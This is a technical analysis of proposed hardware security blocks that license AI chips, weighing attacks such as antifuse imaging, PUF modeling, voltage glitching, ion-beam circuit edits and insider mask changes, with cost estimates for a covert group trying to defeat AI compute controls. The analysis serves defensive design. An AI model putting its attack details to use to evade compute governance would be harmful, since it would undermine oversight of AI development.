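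However, the published method destroys the chip. The researchers had to polish away most of the wiring above the antifuses, so a smuggler who used it on an H100-class chip would learn the chip's secrets but could no longer use the chip. Imaging is most useful to an attacker when many devices share a secret, as they may with a key that decrypts firmware. Petrie would give every block different bits, so imaging one chip would reveal nothing useful about another.

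An attacker would therefore need a way to read the bits while leaving the chip working. Even then, at IOActive's speed, imaging 10,000 blocks of 10,000 bits each would take about 24,000 hours of machine time per chip, or nearly $10 million at $400 an hour. The covert group can afford at most $75,000 a chip. With only 100 such blocks on each chip, the cost would fall to about $98,000, much closer to the group's limit.

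The other contest entries came closer to what someone attacking an off-switch would need, because they got secrets out of chips that still worked. A research paper with the same title as Raspberry Pi's account, *Security through Transparency*, describes five attacks that disturbed the supply voltage or used electromagnetic pulses or laser light. Several made the RP2350 run unapproved software or unlock protected memory, so that the processor itself could read out the secret. A security block could avoid this weakness by having no connection through which a processor can read its secret bits. The block would need to send out only its nonce and would use the secret only for the comparison.

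Designers can also make images harder to interpret. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as a pair of opposites, so that exactly one antifuse in every pair is blown and all the pairs look alike. This doubles the number of antifuses, and it stops working if someone learns to separate the two antifuses in each pair. *Inspection Resistant Memory* (2012) describes a way to encode a secret so that even a few reading errors keep an attacker from recovering it. An attacker who misreads 5 percent of the stored bits would almost certainly learn nothing about the secret. But Zonenberg and colleagues found that their two kinds of image spot differed strongly in brightness, so an attacker who could separate the antifuses might make far fewer errors than that.

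They have not yet reported tests on other antifuse designs or newer manufacturing processes, but they expect the method to apply widely because it depends on how all such antifuses conduct electricity. They also advise against assuming that any memory on a chip is unreadable. Memory has a regular pattern that stands out under a microscope, so the antifuses would also help an attacker find the blocks.

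### Secrets from manufacturing variation

A PUF could replace the antifuses, as Petrie notes, leaving no blown antifuses to photograph. The factory would record the PUF's responses to a list of inputs, called challenges, and give the record to the authorizer. A nonce would determine which challenges to use from the list, and a license would contain the matching responses.

Engineers call a PUF weak if it has only a few responses, which usually serve as a key. A weak PUF in Petrie's block would be a finite secret like the antifuse bits, and licenses would reveal it in the same way. A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses. Each license could therefore use new challenges, which seems to solve the problem of the secret running out.

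The arbiter PUF, a common type of strong PUF, races two electrical signals through a row of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge decides whether the signals stay on their own paths or swap. An arbiter circuit at the end outputs one bit depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages, there are 2^64 possible challenges, about 18 billion billion.

However, only 64 unknown numbers determine all those responses. Each stage delays one signal slightly more than the other, and the difference is fixed when the chip is made. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the standard formula,

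response = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄),

where each w is the delay difference of one stage. Each x is +1 or −1, and anyone who knows the challenge can work it out. Finding the 64 delays from examples is an easy task for machine learning. A hundred licenses with 50 responses each would give the owner 5,000 examples, or 78 for every unknown delay.

Such modeling attacks are well established. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues used data from real chips and simulations to imitate arbiter PUFs of essentially any size. They also imitated several more complicated types up to certain sizes. An attacker with such a model no longer needs the PUF, because the model can predict its responses to new challenges.

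One defense is to run several arbiter PUFs side by side and combine their outputs into one bit, which makes modeling exponentially harder as the number of PUFs grows. But *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* shows how measurements of power use or timing can reveal how many of the PUFs output a 1 before the outputs are combined. With this information, the modeling attack worked on circuits that combined up to 16 PUFs.

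Later designs were also broken within a few years. Researchers proposed the Interpose PUF in 2018 and others broke it in 2020, according to Fei and colleagues. A "heterogeneous feed-forward" design from 2020 lasted until 2024. Passing the usual randomness tests did not guarantee that a design was secure. The Interpose PUF even came with a security proof, according to *Lattice PUF* (2019), but the proof assumed that combined arbiter PUFs are hard to learn, which turned out to be wrong.

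*Lattice PUF* is an attempt at a more resistant design, which its title calls provably secure against machine learning. The proof depends on the difficulty of a lattice problem that also underlies some quantum-resistant cryptography. Other designs pass the PUF's output through a cryptographic hash function. Both approaches may be secure, but a block that used either would rely on cryptography, so the same mathematical advance could break both it and the signature blocks.

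Fei and colleagues want to measure a PUF's resistance to attack without relying on existing attacks. They consider all the PUFs that would fit the responses an attacker has seen, and use random sampling to estimate how well those responses predict the next one. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting how many responses an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy, because attacks on two PUFs may reach the same final accuracy but need very different numbers of responses.

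A model doesn't have to be very accurate to forge a license of 50 responses. If it predicts each response with 90 percent accuracy, it gets the whole license right once in about 190 tries (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005), which takes about three minutes at one guess per second. Noise makes the problem worse. A PUF sometimes gives a different response when its temperature or voltage changes, so the block would have to tolerate a few mismatches to avoid rejecting genuine licenses. If it accepted up to five wrong bits in 50, an attacker who predicted each bit with 75 percent accuracy would need about 140 tries instead of 1.8 million.

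Ordinary stored bits therefore look safer than a strong PUF for Petrie's purpose. The owner cannot calculate anything about the bits that licenses have not yet revealed, and the authorizer can work out in advance when too few will remain.

### Counters that run one way

A counter can replace the random number generator, whose quality is hard to verify. Petrie proposes making each nonce from the block's ID and the number of licenses it has used, so that no nonce repeats. The block records that number by blowing one antifuse for each license, so it needs about 2,000 antifuses for daily licenses over five years. A binary counter could reach 2,000 with only 11 bits, but some of those bits would have to change back from 1 to 0, which antifuses can't do.

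Five years of daily licenses would use 1,825 antifuses, so a counter with 2,000 has 175 spare. A chip that lost power more than 35 times a year would run out of nonces before the five years ended. A larger reserve would take little space on one block, but 10,000 blocks would already need 20 million antifuses at 2,000 each.

With a counter, this design does not need randomness, but it still relies on cryptography because the authorizer signs each license. The location checks of Rajaraman and colleagues also use a running number to avoid needing randomness on the chip, and they still rely on encryption.

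A counter could also improve the shared-secret block. If the first license used bits 1 to 50, the second used bits 51 to 100 and so on, no license would reveal anything about a later one. A secret of 5,000 bits would last for 100 licenses, and an attacker would have to guess 50 unknown bits for each one. The 36-million-year search time would then apply throughout the life of the chip, as long as the counter worked and the bits stayed secret.

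The weak point is the high voltage needed to blow an antifuse. Designs surveyed by Zonenberg and colleagues use 6 to 10.5 volts, while the logic in a modern chip runs at about 1 volt. Petrie proposes that several blocks share a circuit that produces the high voltage, but he warns that an attacker might disable it. The counter would then stop, the nonce would stay the same, and the owner could keep reusing one genuine license. The secret bits in the previous design don't have this problem, because the factory writes them before the chip leaves a trusted building.

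A block could protect itself by blowing the antifuse first, reading it back, and accepting the license only if the bit had changed. An owner who disabled the high voltage would then halt the chip. This defense depends on the reading step, which can also fail. In the RP2350 contest, Aedan Cullen briefly interrupted the power to the antifuse memory while the chip was reading its security settings. The chip read the wrong values and switched its debugging functions back on, which gave him access to the secrets. Raspberry Pi could not fix chips already sold.

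Reading a counter by imaging doesn't help an attacker, because the count isn't secret. Physical damage may even work against the attacker. One preparation method Zonenberg and colleagues tried blew every antifuse in the memory, which in a counter would use up all the remaining licenses.

### A budget that nobody can extend

A counter can also work without licenses. The manufacturer could set a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop permanently. There would be no signing key to steal and no authorizer that could make a mistake, come under pressure or go out of business.

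If the chip blew one antifuse for each day's worth of clock cycles, a three-year budget would need 1,095 antifuses. An ordinary counter would track the cycles within each day and lose its count when the power went off. The chip should therefore blow each antifuse at the start of a day's worth of cycles, so that an owner who cut the power early would lose the remaining cycles instead of gaining uncounted use.

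The budget limits lawful users and smugglers alike. A new chip diverted to Shenzhen would arrive with three years of work left. As calculated earlier, a covert group with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so three-year budgets would let it do that almost four times. To keep the group below 10^26 operations, each chip's budget would have to be shorter than 290 days. Lawful owners would then have to replace a $25,000 chip every nine or ten months of use, which few would accept.

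A fixed budget is therefore more useful as a backstop. If someone stole the authorizer's key or found a way to forge licenses, the chips already in use would still stop once their budget ran out. This limits how long the damage lasts, but not how much work the chips do in the meantime.

Chip designers first considered expiry dates for commercial reasons. In 2008, Gupta and Kahng suggested in *Bounded-Lifetime Integrated Circuits* that companies could sell time-limited access to chips and stop supporting old models. They also saw an engineering benefit, because a chip that only has to last three years needs less safety margin than one built for ten. They knew of no mechanism that could keep measuring time while a chip was unplugged, so they focused on limiting its total time in use.

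### Wear as a clock

Gupta and Kahng were concerned that attackers could reset a stored count, and proposed measuring time by physical wear instead. One of their methods uses electromigration, in which an electric current slowly moves the metal atoms in a thin wire until the wire breaks. The chip would contain a set of wires designed to fail early, and a circuit would disable it once enough of them had broken. The time to failure follows an empirical rule,

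t = (A / J^n) × exp(E / kT),

where J is the current density and T is the absolute temperature. A, n and E are constants found by experiment, and k is Boltzmann's constant.

Temperature has a large effect because it is in the exponent. With E at 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper wiring, a wire at 87°C lasts less than half as long as one at 77°C. An owner could therefore extend a chip's life by cooling it well, which data centers do anyway. Gupta and Kahng suggest placing the wires in a corner of the chip where the temperature is steady, or having the chip warm them to compensate for cooler surroundings.

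Individual wires also vary in how long they last. To reduce this variation, the proposed design arranges the wires so that each begins to wear out only after the previous one has failed. The average lifetimes add up, while the random differences partly cancel. For N wires, the relative spread in total lifetime shrinks by a factor of the square root of N, so if single wires varied by 30 percent, a chain of 100 would vary by 3 percent.

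Their other method uses the gradual weakening of transistors under voltage. This wear grows roughly with the fourth root of time, quickly at first and then very slowly, so a small error in measuring it becomes a large error in the chip's estimated age. A chip that overestimated its wear by 5 percent would overestimate its age by more than 20 percent. Both methods disable the chip through a single signal, and an attacker able to edit circuits could attack that signal without touching the wires or transistors that wear out.

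*Lemonade from Lemons* (Deng, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) uses wear to limit how many times a piece of hardware can be used. Its main example is a phone whose owner logs in up to 50 times a day for five years, or about 91,250 times. Each login depends on parts that wear out after that many uses. A thief trying to guess a password of at least eight characters would almost certainly wear out the parts first.

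The parts must survive all the legitimate uses and then fail soon after, but single devices wear out at very different rates. *Lemonade from Lemons* proposes spreading the secret across many tiny mechanical switches, using codes that can recover it as long as enough switches still work. This reduces the number of switches for one such connection from 4 billion to about 800,000. That is still a lot for a single lock, and ordinary chip factories don't make these switches.

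A limit on uses could address the main weakness of Petrie's shared-secret block, that an attacker can keep guessing. Suppose a block allowed 200 attempts in its life, 100 of them for genuine licenses. An owner who had seen 100 licenses would need about 68 million guesses on average but would have only 100, giving about a 1 in 700,000 chance of success. Antifuses could provide this limit more easily than mechanical switches if the block blew one for every attempt, not just every accepted license.

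### Chips that destroy themselves

Such a block stops working permanently once it has used up its attempts, which is a mild form of self-destruction. Researchers have built or proposed more drastic forms. *Lemonade from Lemons* cites a 2014 design for a chip that shatters and a 2016 design for a transistor that can destroy itself. 3DTested's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* reports that a University of Vermont team presented circuits that combine a PUF with a self-destruct mechanism. *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* describes a vault that stores secrets in specially made molecules and erases them after too many wrong passwords. Such molecules would be hard to use inside a running AI chip.

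As with tamper-responding enclosures, the hard part is choosing a trigger that won't destroy lawful chips. A limit on wrong guesses has a clear trigger that needs no sensor or battery. But a hacker who reached the controllers in a lawful data center could send 100 wrong answers to every block and ruin all 10,000 chips, worth $250 million, in less than two minutes. Longer delays between attempts would give the owner time to notice. With one attempt per hour, the same attack would take four days, but a chip would have to wait an extra hour if a transmission error made a genuine license fail.

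## Must an attacker defeat every block?

Petrie's case for putting thousands of security blocks on a chip is that they reverse the usual odds in computer security. Normally a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. With security blocks, the attacker would have to succeed thousands of times on the same chip without breaking it. Petrie's argument depends on four claims:

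1. Every useful path through the chip runs through security blocks.
2. The blocks fail independently, so defeating one doesn't help with the next.
3. Removing a block damages the ordinary logic beside it.
4. The cost of an attack grows with the number of blocks.

All four hold up well against someone altering finished chips one at a time, but much less well against an attack that reaches many blocks at once.

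### All of the blocks or most of them

In his introduction, Petrie writes that an attacker would have to circumvent "every single security block". When he describes the design, the attacker has to disable only "the majority". The difference is enormous for an attacker who is good but not perfect. Suppose an attack works on 99 percent of blocks, the attacker gets one try at each, and the chip has 10,000 independent blocks. The chance of opening all of them is

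0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10^-44,

which is zero for practical purposes. If a majority is enough, the same attacker can expect to open 9,900 blocks and will practically always succeed.

Which version is more accurate depends on the chip's layout. Petrie reasons that a fault in any part of the chip makes the whole computation wrong. However, an attacker could switch off any cores that stay locked, as chip makers do with defective ones. With 75 blocks in each of an H100's 132 cores and a 99 percent chance of defeating each block, the attacker would have a 47 percent chance (0.99^75) of unlocking any given core. That would leave about 62 working cores, nearly half the chip.

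An attacker would find it much harder to do without the blocks on routes that all the cores share. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks control the main data routes and the connections to memory, and the chip needs every one of them. The attacker would defeat all 1,000 on only about one chip in 23,000. Most of the protection therefore comes from blocks that every part of the chip needs, and auditors checking the layout for unguarded routes should count those blocks separately.

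### Disturbing a check

Fault injection, which disturbs a circuit at the moment it makes a decision, has worked well against single checkpoints. Several of the attacks on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 used it. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) bypassed the entire boot security of an Nvidia processor found in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges and extract decryption keys.

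Petrie answers that such disturbances are usually unreliable, and that an attacker would have to repeat them on thousands of separate circuits. But unreliability matters less when the attacker can try again. *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault injection, recommends judging an attack by its average time to success. In its example, an attack that works 0.1 percent of the time at 1,000 tries a minute takes one minute on average, while one that works 1 percent of the time at ten tries a minute takes ten minutes.

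The figure of 10^-44 applies to an attacker who gets only one try at each block. An attacker who could retry without penalty would have about 100 locked blocks left after the first round and about one after the second. After the third, there would be a 99 percent chance that every block was open.

The usage allowance makes it harder to open blocks one by one, because each block closes again when its allowance runs out. A 48-bit counter can hold at most about 1.8 days of work for a block in constant use. To keep 10,000 such blocks open, the attacker would have to open one every 16 seconds on every chip. At one block a minute, about 2,600 would be open when the first one closed.

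A single voltage disturbance can affect many blocks at once because they share a power supply. Petrie therefore proposes that each block run its critical check at a random moment, so that a disturbance timed for one block comes at the wrong time for the others. *ARMORY* (2021), which simulates faults in programs for small Arm processors, supports this, describing a random delay between two runs of a check as very effective because the same fault is unlikely to hit both. Still, with 10,000 blocks, each disturbance might catch a few at a vulnerable moment, and the attacker could gradually open more of them.

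Petrie also suggests that each block contain a detector that resets the allowance when it senses a disturbance. A failed attempt would then close blocks that the attacker had already opened, so the attacker would need to open all of them at once. This makes the detector at least as important as the number of blocks, and a weakness in its design would appear in every block.

Redundant circuits inside a block can also fail at the point where their outputs are combined. The OpenTitan security chip runs two copies of its processor, and a comparison circuit raises an alarm if their outputs differ. *SYNFI* (2022) found that an attacker who had already disturbed one copy could suppress the alarm with one more fault, in the comparison circuit. Petrie recommends several usage counters per block. If their results all fed into one wire that switched on the essential logic, a single fault in that wire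 could defeat them too.

### What the blocks share

The blocks are mostly copies of one design on one piece of silicon, so it is optimistic to assume that they fail independently. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in processors for cars and spacecraft. Two copies of a processor check each other, but a single fault can cause the same error in both, and the comparison then misses it. The usual remedy is to run the second copy slightly later, so that a disturbance affects the two copies when they are in different states.

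Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that all the blocks share a flaw that would let an attacker open every one of them. The attacker's overall chance is then

0.01 + 0.99 × (2 × 10^-44) ≈ 0.01.

Almost all the risk now comes from the shared flaw, and adding blocks doesn't reduce it. With these figures, an attacker's chance of beating every block individually falls below 1 percent at 459 blocks. Both percentages are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much, because nobody could credibly claim that a complicated circuit has less than a 10^-44 chance of containing a serious mistake.

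The blocks share at least six things:

| Shared element | How one failure could affect many blocks | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | A logical mistake appears in every copy | Several types of block, designed separately |
| Power and clock | One disturbance reaches many checks | Random timing and disturbance detectors |
| Public key | One stolen or broken private key licenses every block | Different keys for different groups of blocks |
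| Message controller | It can withhold every license or send all blocks the same malformed message | Strict checking of messages inside each block |
| Voltage source for antifuses | Disabling it stops the license counters in all the blocks it serves | Confirming that an antifuse has changed before accepting a license |
| Manufacturing masks | One altered set changes every chip it prints | Imaging a sample of chips |

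The circuits that factories use to test chips could be a seventh, if they gave access to the usage counters.

Petrie suggests that chip designers vary the blocks' cryptography and also generate several physical layouts from the same circuit description. These layouts might respond differently to a voltage disturbance, but they would all contain any logical mistake in the description. *ResiLogic* (2024) describes a way to measure how much variety helps. Its test system injects faults into two circuits that should differ and records when both give the same wrong answer. Designers could test types of security block in a similar way before making a chip.

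The placement of different types of block also matters. Suppose a chip has four types, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw that opens all blocks of that type. If the attacker needs all four types to fail, the chance is one in 100 million. If any three are enough, it is about one in 250,000. But if each type guards its own quarter of the chip and each quarter can work alone, the attacker has about a 4 percent chance of getting at least a quarter of the chip. Every core should therefore depend on all four types. Even then, the teams designing the four types might make the same mistake, especially if they worked from one specification.

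### Rewiring a chip with an ion beam

An attacker could alter a block permanently instead of fooling it repeatedly. A focused ion beam can cut wires inside a chip and, with suitable gases, lay down new ones. Chip makers use this technique, called circuit editing, to test corrections before paying for new masks, and bypassing a lock would be similar work. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) describes how specialists remove or modify transistors, sometimes in finished modules that then work in real systems.

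Petrie's main objection is that chips more advanced than the 7-nanometer generation have features too small for most common ion-beam tools. He cites *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016) on the limits of ion beams at 14 nanometers. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* had already predicted in 2011 that 11-nanometer chips would require holes less than 40 nanometers wide and beams about 1 nanometer across.

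Engineers have since edited more advanced chips than that with cruder holes. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) reports successful edits on 7-nanometer chips, although the equipment of the time could not make holes narrower than 100 nanometers. The "7-nanometer" label refers to a manufacturing generation, not the size of every feature, so an operator can look for a spot with more room. EAG Laboratories sells this service, so its report calls for some caution, but *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) reports a comparable success on a 12-nanometer chip. To fix a timing fault, engineers trimmed away half the area of a driver circuit from underneath, and the edited chips no longer had the fault. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents similar work on advanced chips at Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's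 AI chips.

Limited resolution therefore makes editing difficult but not impossible. The finest wires on an H100-class chip repeat roughly every 30 nanometers, so a 100-nanometer hole would cut across about three of them. EAG Laboratories says that even on 20- and 28-nanometer chips, operators usually can't reach the target directly and need special techniques. This supports Petrie's plan to pack the license check tightly against the essential logic, because an attacker with no clear spot to cut has to risk damaging something the chip needs.

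Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* gives another reason editing could cause damage. Modern chips have thinner insulating layers, so an edit is more likely to change how nearby transistors perform. Thermo Fisher makes and sells circuit-editing machines, including one with a gentler beam meant to reduce this risk.

If a single wire carries permission to the essential logic, an attacker can change that wire instead of removing a whole block. Petrie's extra counters would therefore help against such edits only if each one controlled the essential logic separately. No one knows how often an edit would damage that logic, because no block has been built in silicon to test.

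The next generation of chips may be harder to edit with ion beams. Operators often work from the back because many layers of wiring cover the front, but manufacturers are starting to put power wiring on the back. Operators now thin the silicon on that side, which would destroy the power connections. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) predicts that most high-performance chips will have more than ten metal layers on the front. Most local wiring would lie at the bottom of these layers, where ion beams have little clear access. The paper proposes using simulations and test data from the chip's designers to find the best openings, but an outside attacker wouldn't normally have those data.

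According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Intel already has such a process in production, and Samsung and TSMC plan to follow. Chips with security blocks are years away, so many of them could have this protection.

Power wiring on the back also blocks the lasers that attackers use for fault injection, but X-rays can still get through. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026) describes how a beam about 1.6 micrometers wide disturbed circuits buried in an advanced chip. A security block with 40,000 transistors would be about 20 micrometers wide at the H100's density, so such a beam could hit a small part of one block. But the radiation slows transistors gradually as the dose builds up, rather than flipping one decision at the right moment. The engineers were looking for manufacturing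 defects and did not try to defeat a security check.

### The cost of ten thousand edits

The table shows how the number of blocks affects the cost. It assumes that each edit takes ten minutes and defeats one checkpoint, and that an ion-beam machine with an operator costs $400 an hour, a rate a university may charge.

| Checkpoints per chip | Machine time per chip | Machine time for 10,000 chips | Cost per chip |
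|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 69 days | $67 |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 190 years | $67,000 |
| 10,000 | 69 days | 1,900 years | $670,000 |

The covert group can spend at most $75,000 per chip, so a single block would hardly slow it down. With 1,000 blocks, the edits alone would use up most of that limit, and the group would have to run 190 machines for a year. With 10,000 blocks, the cost would be about nine times the limit, and still more than four times the limit if the group only had to defeat half of them.

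Ten minutes per edit is probably too fast for work that depends on a skilled operator. EAG Laboratories describes jobs that take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At two hours per edit, defeating a single checkpoint would still be cheap at $800 per chip, but defeating 1,000 blocks would cost $800,000 per chip. EAG also says it can copy a proven edit to hundreds of devices, but the covert group would need 100 million edits to open 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips.

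Other parts of the attacker's work don't grow with the number of blocks. Operators normally navigate the chip with the designer's layout files, which an outsider would have to steal or reconstruct by taking chips apart. If the blocks were identical, the attacker would need to reconstruct only one. Petrie's varied layouts would force the attacker to repeat this work for each layout.

Mistakes would add to the cost, because a botched edit may make a second attempt impossible. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) warns that even experts don't succeed every time. *Success! Case Studies of 90+% Yield for 65nm/40nm Full-Thickness Backside Circuit Edit* (Niles and Kee, 2010) treats a success rate of more than 90 percent as a notable result on the chips of that time. An attacker who succeeded on 90 percent of blocks would defeat all 75 blocks in about one core in 2,700, or one core in every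 20 chips. To have an even chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks on a chip, the attacker would have to fail no more than about once in 14,000 edits.

### Changing the design before production

An insider who altered the circuit description or the masks could defeat 10,000 blocks with no more work than defeating one, because the factory would copy the change into every block on every chip.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied a version of this attack that one person with access to the files could carry out. Designers build chips largely from small ready-made circuits called standard cells. The insider replaces one cell with another from the same library. The researchers examined electron-microscope images, taken from the back, of four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer generations. In all four, they found cells that do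 different things but look the same or nearly the same. Most pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

Dorschel and colleagues used such lookalikes to design a backdoor in Ibex, the small open-source processor that OpenTitan duplicates. The backdoor lets an attacker gain privileges that the processor should refuse, and an inspector couldn't see it in images like those in the study. The 28-nanometer chip was markedly more vulnerable than the older ones. The study did not examine AI chips, which are several generations newer, but the trend is worrying.

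This limits what Petrie's sample audits can achieve. Even if a sample of 300 chips included an altered one, the inspectors would have to recognize the change. If an insider had altered the masks, every chip would contain the change, so a single chip could reveal it. But if the altered cells looked correct in the images, the inspectors could take apart every chip and find nothing. A larger sample only improves the odds of including a chip from a small altered batch.

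Designers can reduce the problem by leaving lookalike cells out of sensitive circuits, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on area or speed. Other imaging methods could distinguish some of the pairs, though using them across a whole chip would be expensive. Inspectors could also run a simple, non-destructive test by withholding licenses and checking that each security block halts. This would catch a block that is always open, but not one that opens in response to a secret signal.

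Imaging also can't find a backdoor that was already in the approved design, because the finished chip would match that design. Reviewers would therefore have to examine the circuit description as well. Dorschel and colleagues assume the design can be trusted. They also exclude the case where the whole factory is malicious and could make changes that ordinary images don't show.

Petrie and Aarne note that spreading security logic deep inside a chip may make it harder to disable, but also makes outside audits harder. They suggest keeping the logic in separate blocks whose design can be public. A manufacturer could publish the license check in Petrie's blocks, but auditors would still need access to the rest of the layout to confirm that every path runs through the blocks.

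### When lawful chips lock

As with manufacturing faults, the risk that a block wrongly locks a lawful chip grows with the number of blocks. If each block wrongly locks once in a million renewals, and a chip needs all 10,000 of its blocks, the share of chips that lock at each renewal is

1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 1 percent.

A data center with 10,000 chips would lose about 100 of them each time. With 1,000 blocks per chip, it would lose ten. Petrie and Aarne aim for false alarms to be rare in their guarded processor, and they guess that owners would typically consider a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent significant. Losing 1 percent of the chips until the next renewal would already reach that level, not counting training jobs that stop when a single chip drops out.

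Some of these failures would be temporary, such as an error in transmitting a license. If the block still had some allowance left, it could generate a new nonce and try again. If failures were independent, the chance of both attempts failing would be one in a trillion per block. But the extra allowance would also keep a diverted chip running longer, and retrying wouldn't help if the block were broken.

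The standard protection against broken parts is spares. *A Survey of fault mitigation techniques for multi-core architectures* (2021) describes triple modular redundancy, in which three copies do the same work so that the system can correct an error in one. A chip could arrange its 10,000 blocks in about 3,333 groups of three and let each group's essential logic run when at least two of its blocks hold valid permission. If the faults were independent, about one chip in 100 million would then wrongly lock at each renewal.

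This would be a large sacrifice in security. The attacker who opens 99 percent of blocks in one try would now need only two blocks in each group, and would succeed with a group 99.97 percent of the time. The chance of opening the whole chip would be

0.9997^3,333 ≈ 37 percent,

compared with 10^-44 when the chip needs every block. The groups tolerate the attacker's failures just as they tolerate honest faults. An attacker limited by machine time would gain less. At ten minutes per edit, opening two thirds of the blocks would still cost about $440,000 per chip.

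Allowing one locked block anywhere on the chip would be a better compromise in theory. The share of chips that wrongly lock at each renewal would fall from 1 percent to 0.005 percent, while the attacker's chance of success would rise only to about 10^-42. But the chip would need a shared circuit to detect the locked block and work around it, and an attacker could target that circuit. The chip could instead switch off any core with a locked block, so an accidental fault would disable less than 1 percent of the chip. But this would also let the attacker from the first example use 62 of the 132 cores.

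None of these measures protects lawful owners from a flaw that locks many blocks at once. Using several types of block makes such a flaw more likely. If each of four types has an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw that locks lawful chips, a chip that needs all four has about a 4 percent chance of being affected. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner could repair the blocks afterwards, because their logic is part of the silicon. To prevent such flaws, Petrie would rely on the methods chip designers already use to check other ready-made circuits.

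## How the designs compare against stronger attackers

Nobody can repair a security block once it is in silicon, so its designers have to decide in advance which attacks it must withstand. The table compares five designs by what an attacker gains from one successful attack. It leaves out ion-beam edits, which cost about the same per block regardless of what the block checks.

| What the attacker can do | Firmware lock | Guarded processor | Signature blocks | Shared-key blocks | Shared-secret blocks |
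|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a software bug | All chips with that firmware | All chips until an update | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Observe and disturb one chip | That chip | The chips in that enclosure, after a break-in | One block, until its allowance runs out | One block, for good if its key leaks | One block, for good if its bits leak |
| Read out stored bits | False reports, but no licenses | False reports, but no licenses | Nothing | One block, if the chip survives | One block, if the chip survives |
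| Break the signature scheme | All chips | All chips | All chips, with no repair | Nothing | Nothing |
| Corrupt the factory | All altered chips | All altered chips | All altered chips | All chips whose keys leaked | All chips whose bits leaked |

The firmware lock and the guarded processor are about equally vulnerable to software bugs. The processor's enclosure keeps out tools, but an attacker can still exploit a bug by sending a malformed message through the data connection. Security blocks run no software, but they could contain a logic error, which would permanently unlock every chip.

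The firmware lock is weak against physical disturbance because the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes. The guarded processor depends on its enclosure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for such devices, does not explicitly cover state attackers, and the paper calls for a tougher specification.

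Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for a block's defenses. He mentions detectors for voltage disturbances, as well as constant-time circuits and random masking, which hide secrets from anyone measuring the chip. But a signature block has no secret to hide, so it would need only the detectors. His objection is stronger for shared-key blocks, because power measurements might reveal a key without harming the chip.

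The time this would take depends on how often the block lets the attacker try a license. Suppose finding one key takes 10,000 measurements, though the real number varies enormously between circuits. If the block enforces a one-second delay between license attempts, the attacker needs 2.8 hours per key, and more than three years to work through 10,000 blocks one at a time. Without the delay, each key might take only seconds. Petrie specifies a one-second delay for his shared-secret blocks but not for these.

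Shared-secret blocks can also leak information through their power use. The guessing times calculated earlier assume that an attacker learns only that a license was wrong. If the chip's power use also revealed exactly how many of the 50 bits were right, an attacker could work out the whole 10,000-bit secret from about 10,000 wrong licenses, which would take under three hours at one attempt per second. The comparison circuit must therefore use the same power no matter how many bits match. A lifetime limit of a few hundred attempts would also help.

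Shared-key blocks are easier to read by imaging because they store less data. Ten thousand of them hold 2.56 million key bits, while the same number of shared-secret blocks hold 100 million bits. If someone could image antifuses as fast as IOActive did, but without destroying the chip, reading the keys would take 625 hours and cost $250,000 at $400 an hour. Reading the shared secrets would cost nearly $10 million. With only 1,000 shared-key blocks, the cost would fall to $25,000, well within the covert group's limit of $75,000 per chip.

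An attack from inside the factory is harder to detect against stored secrets than against signature blocks. To defeat signature blocks, someone has to alter the hardware, and inspectors might see the change. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list checking a scanned chip against its design as an open problem, and count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips. With stored secrets, a dishonest employee only has to copy the list while the factory writes it into the chips. The chips would be unaltered, so imaging would not reveal the theft. Petrie assumes that a trusted facility writes the bits, and that facility would need protection as good as the authorizer's own.

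### Failing everywhere or chip by chip

Signature blocks and shared-secret blocks have opposite strengths. A signature block contains nothing worth stealing, but anyone who steals the authorizer's private key, or calculates it from the public key, can license every chip that relies on it at almost no further cost. The chips would accept the forged licenses as real, and a chip's owner would no longer have to contact the authorizer, which might not notice for a long time.

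Such a break would not affect shared-secret blocks, whose bits an attacker has to read or guess separately for each chip. Whether the break is worth its cost depends heavily on how many chips the attacker wants. Suppose a state spent $10 billion on a machine that could break the signatures. For 10,000 chips, that is $1 million per chip, more than the $670,000 it might cost to edit 10,000 blocks on each one. The cost would fall to $10,000 per chip if the state wanted a million chips.

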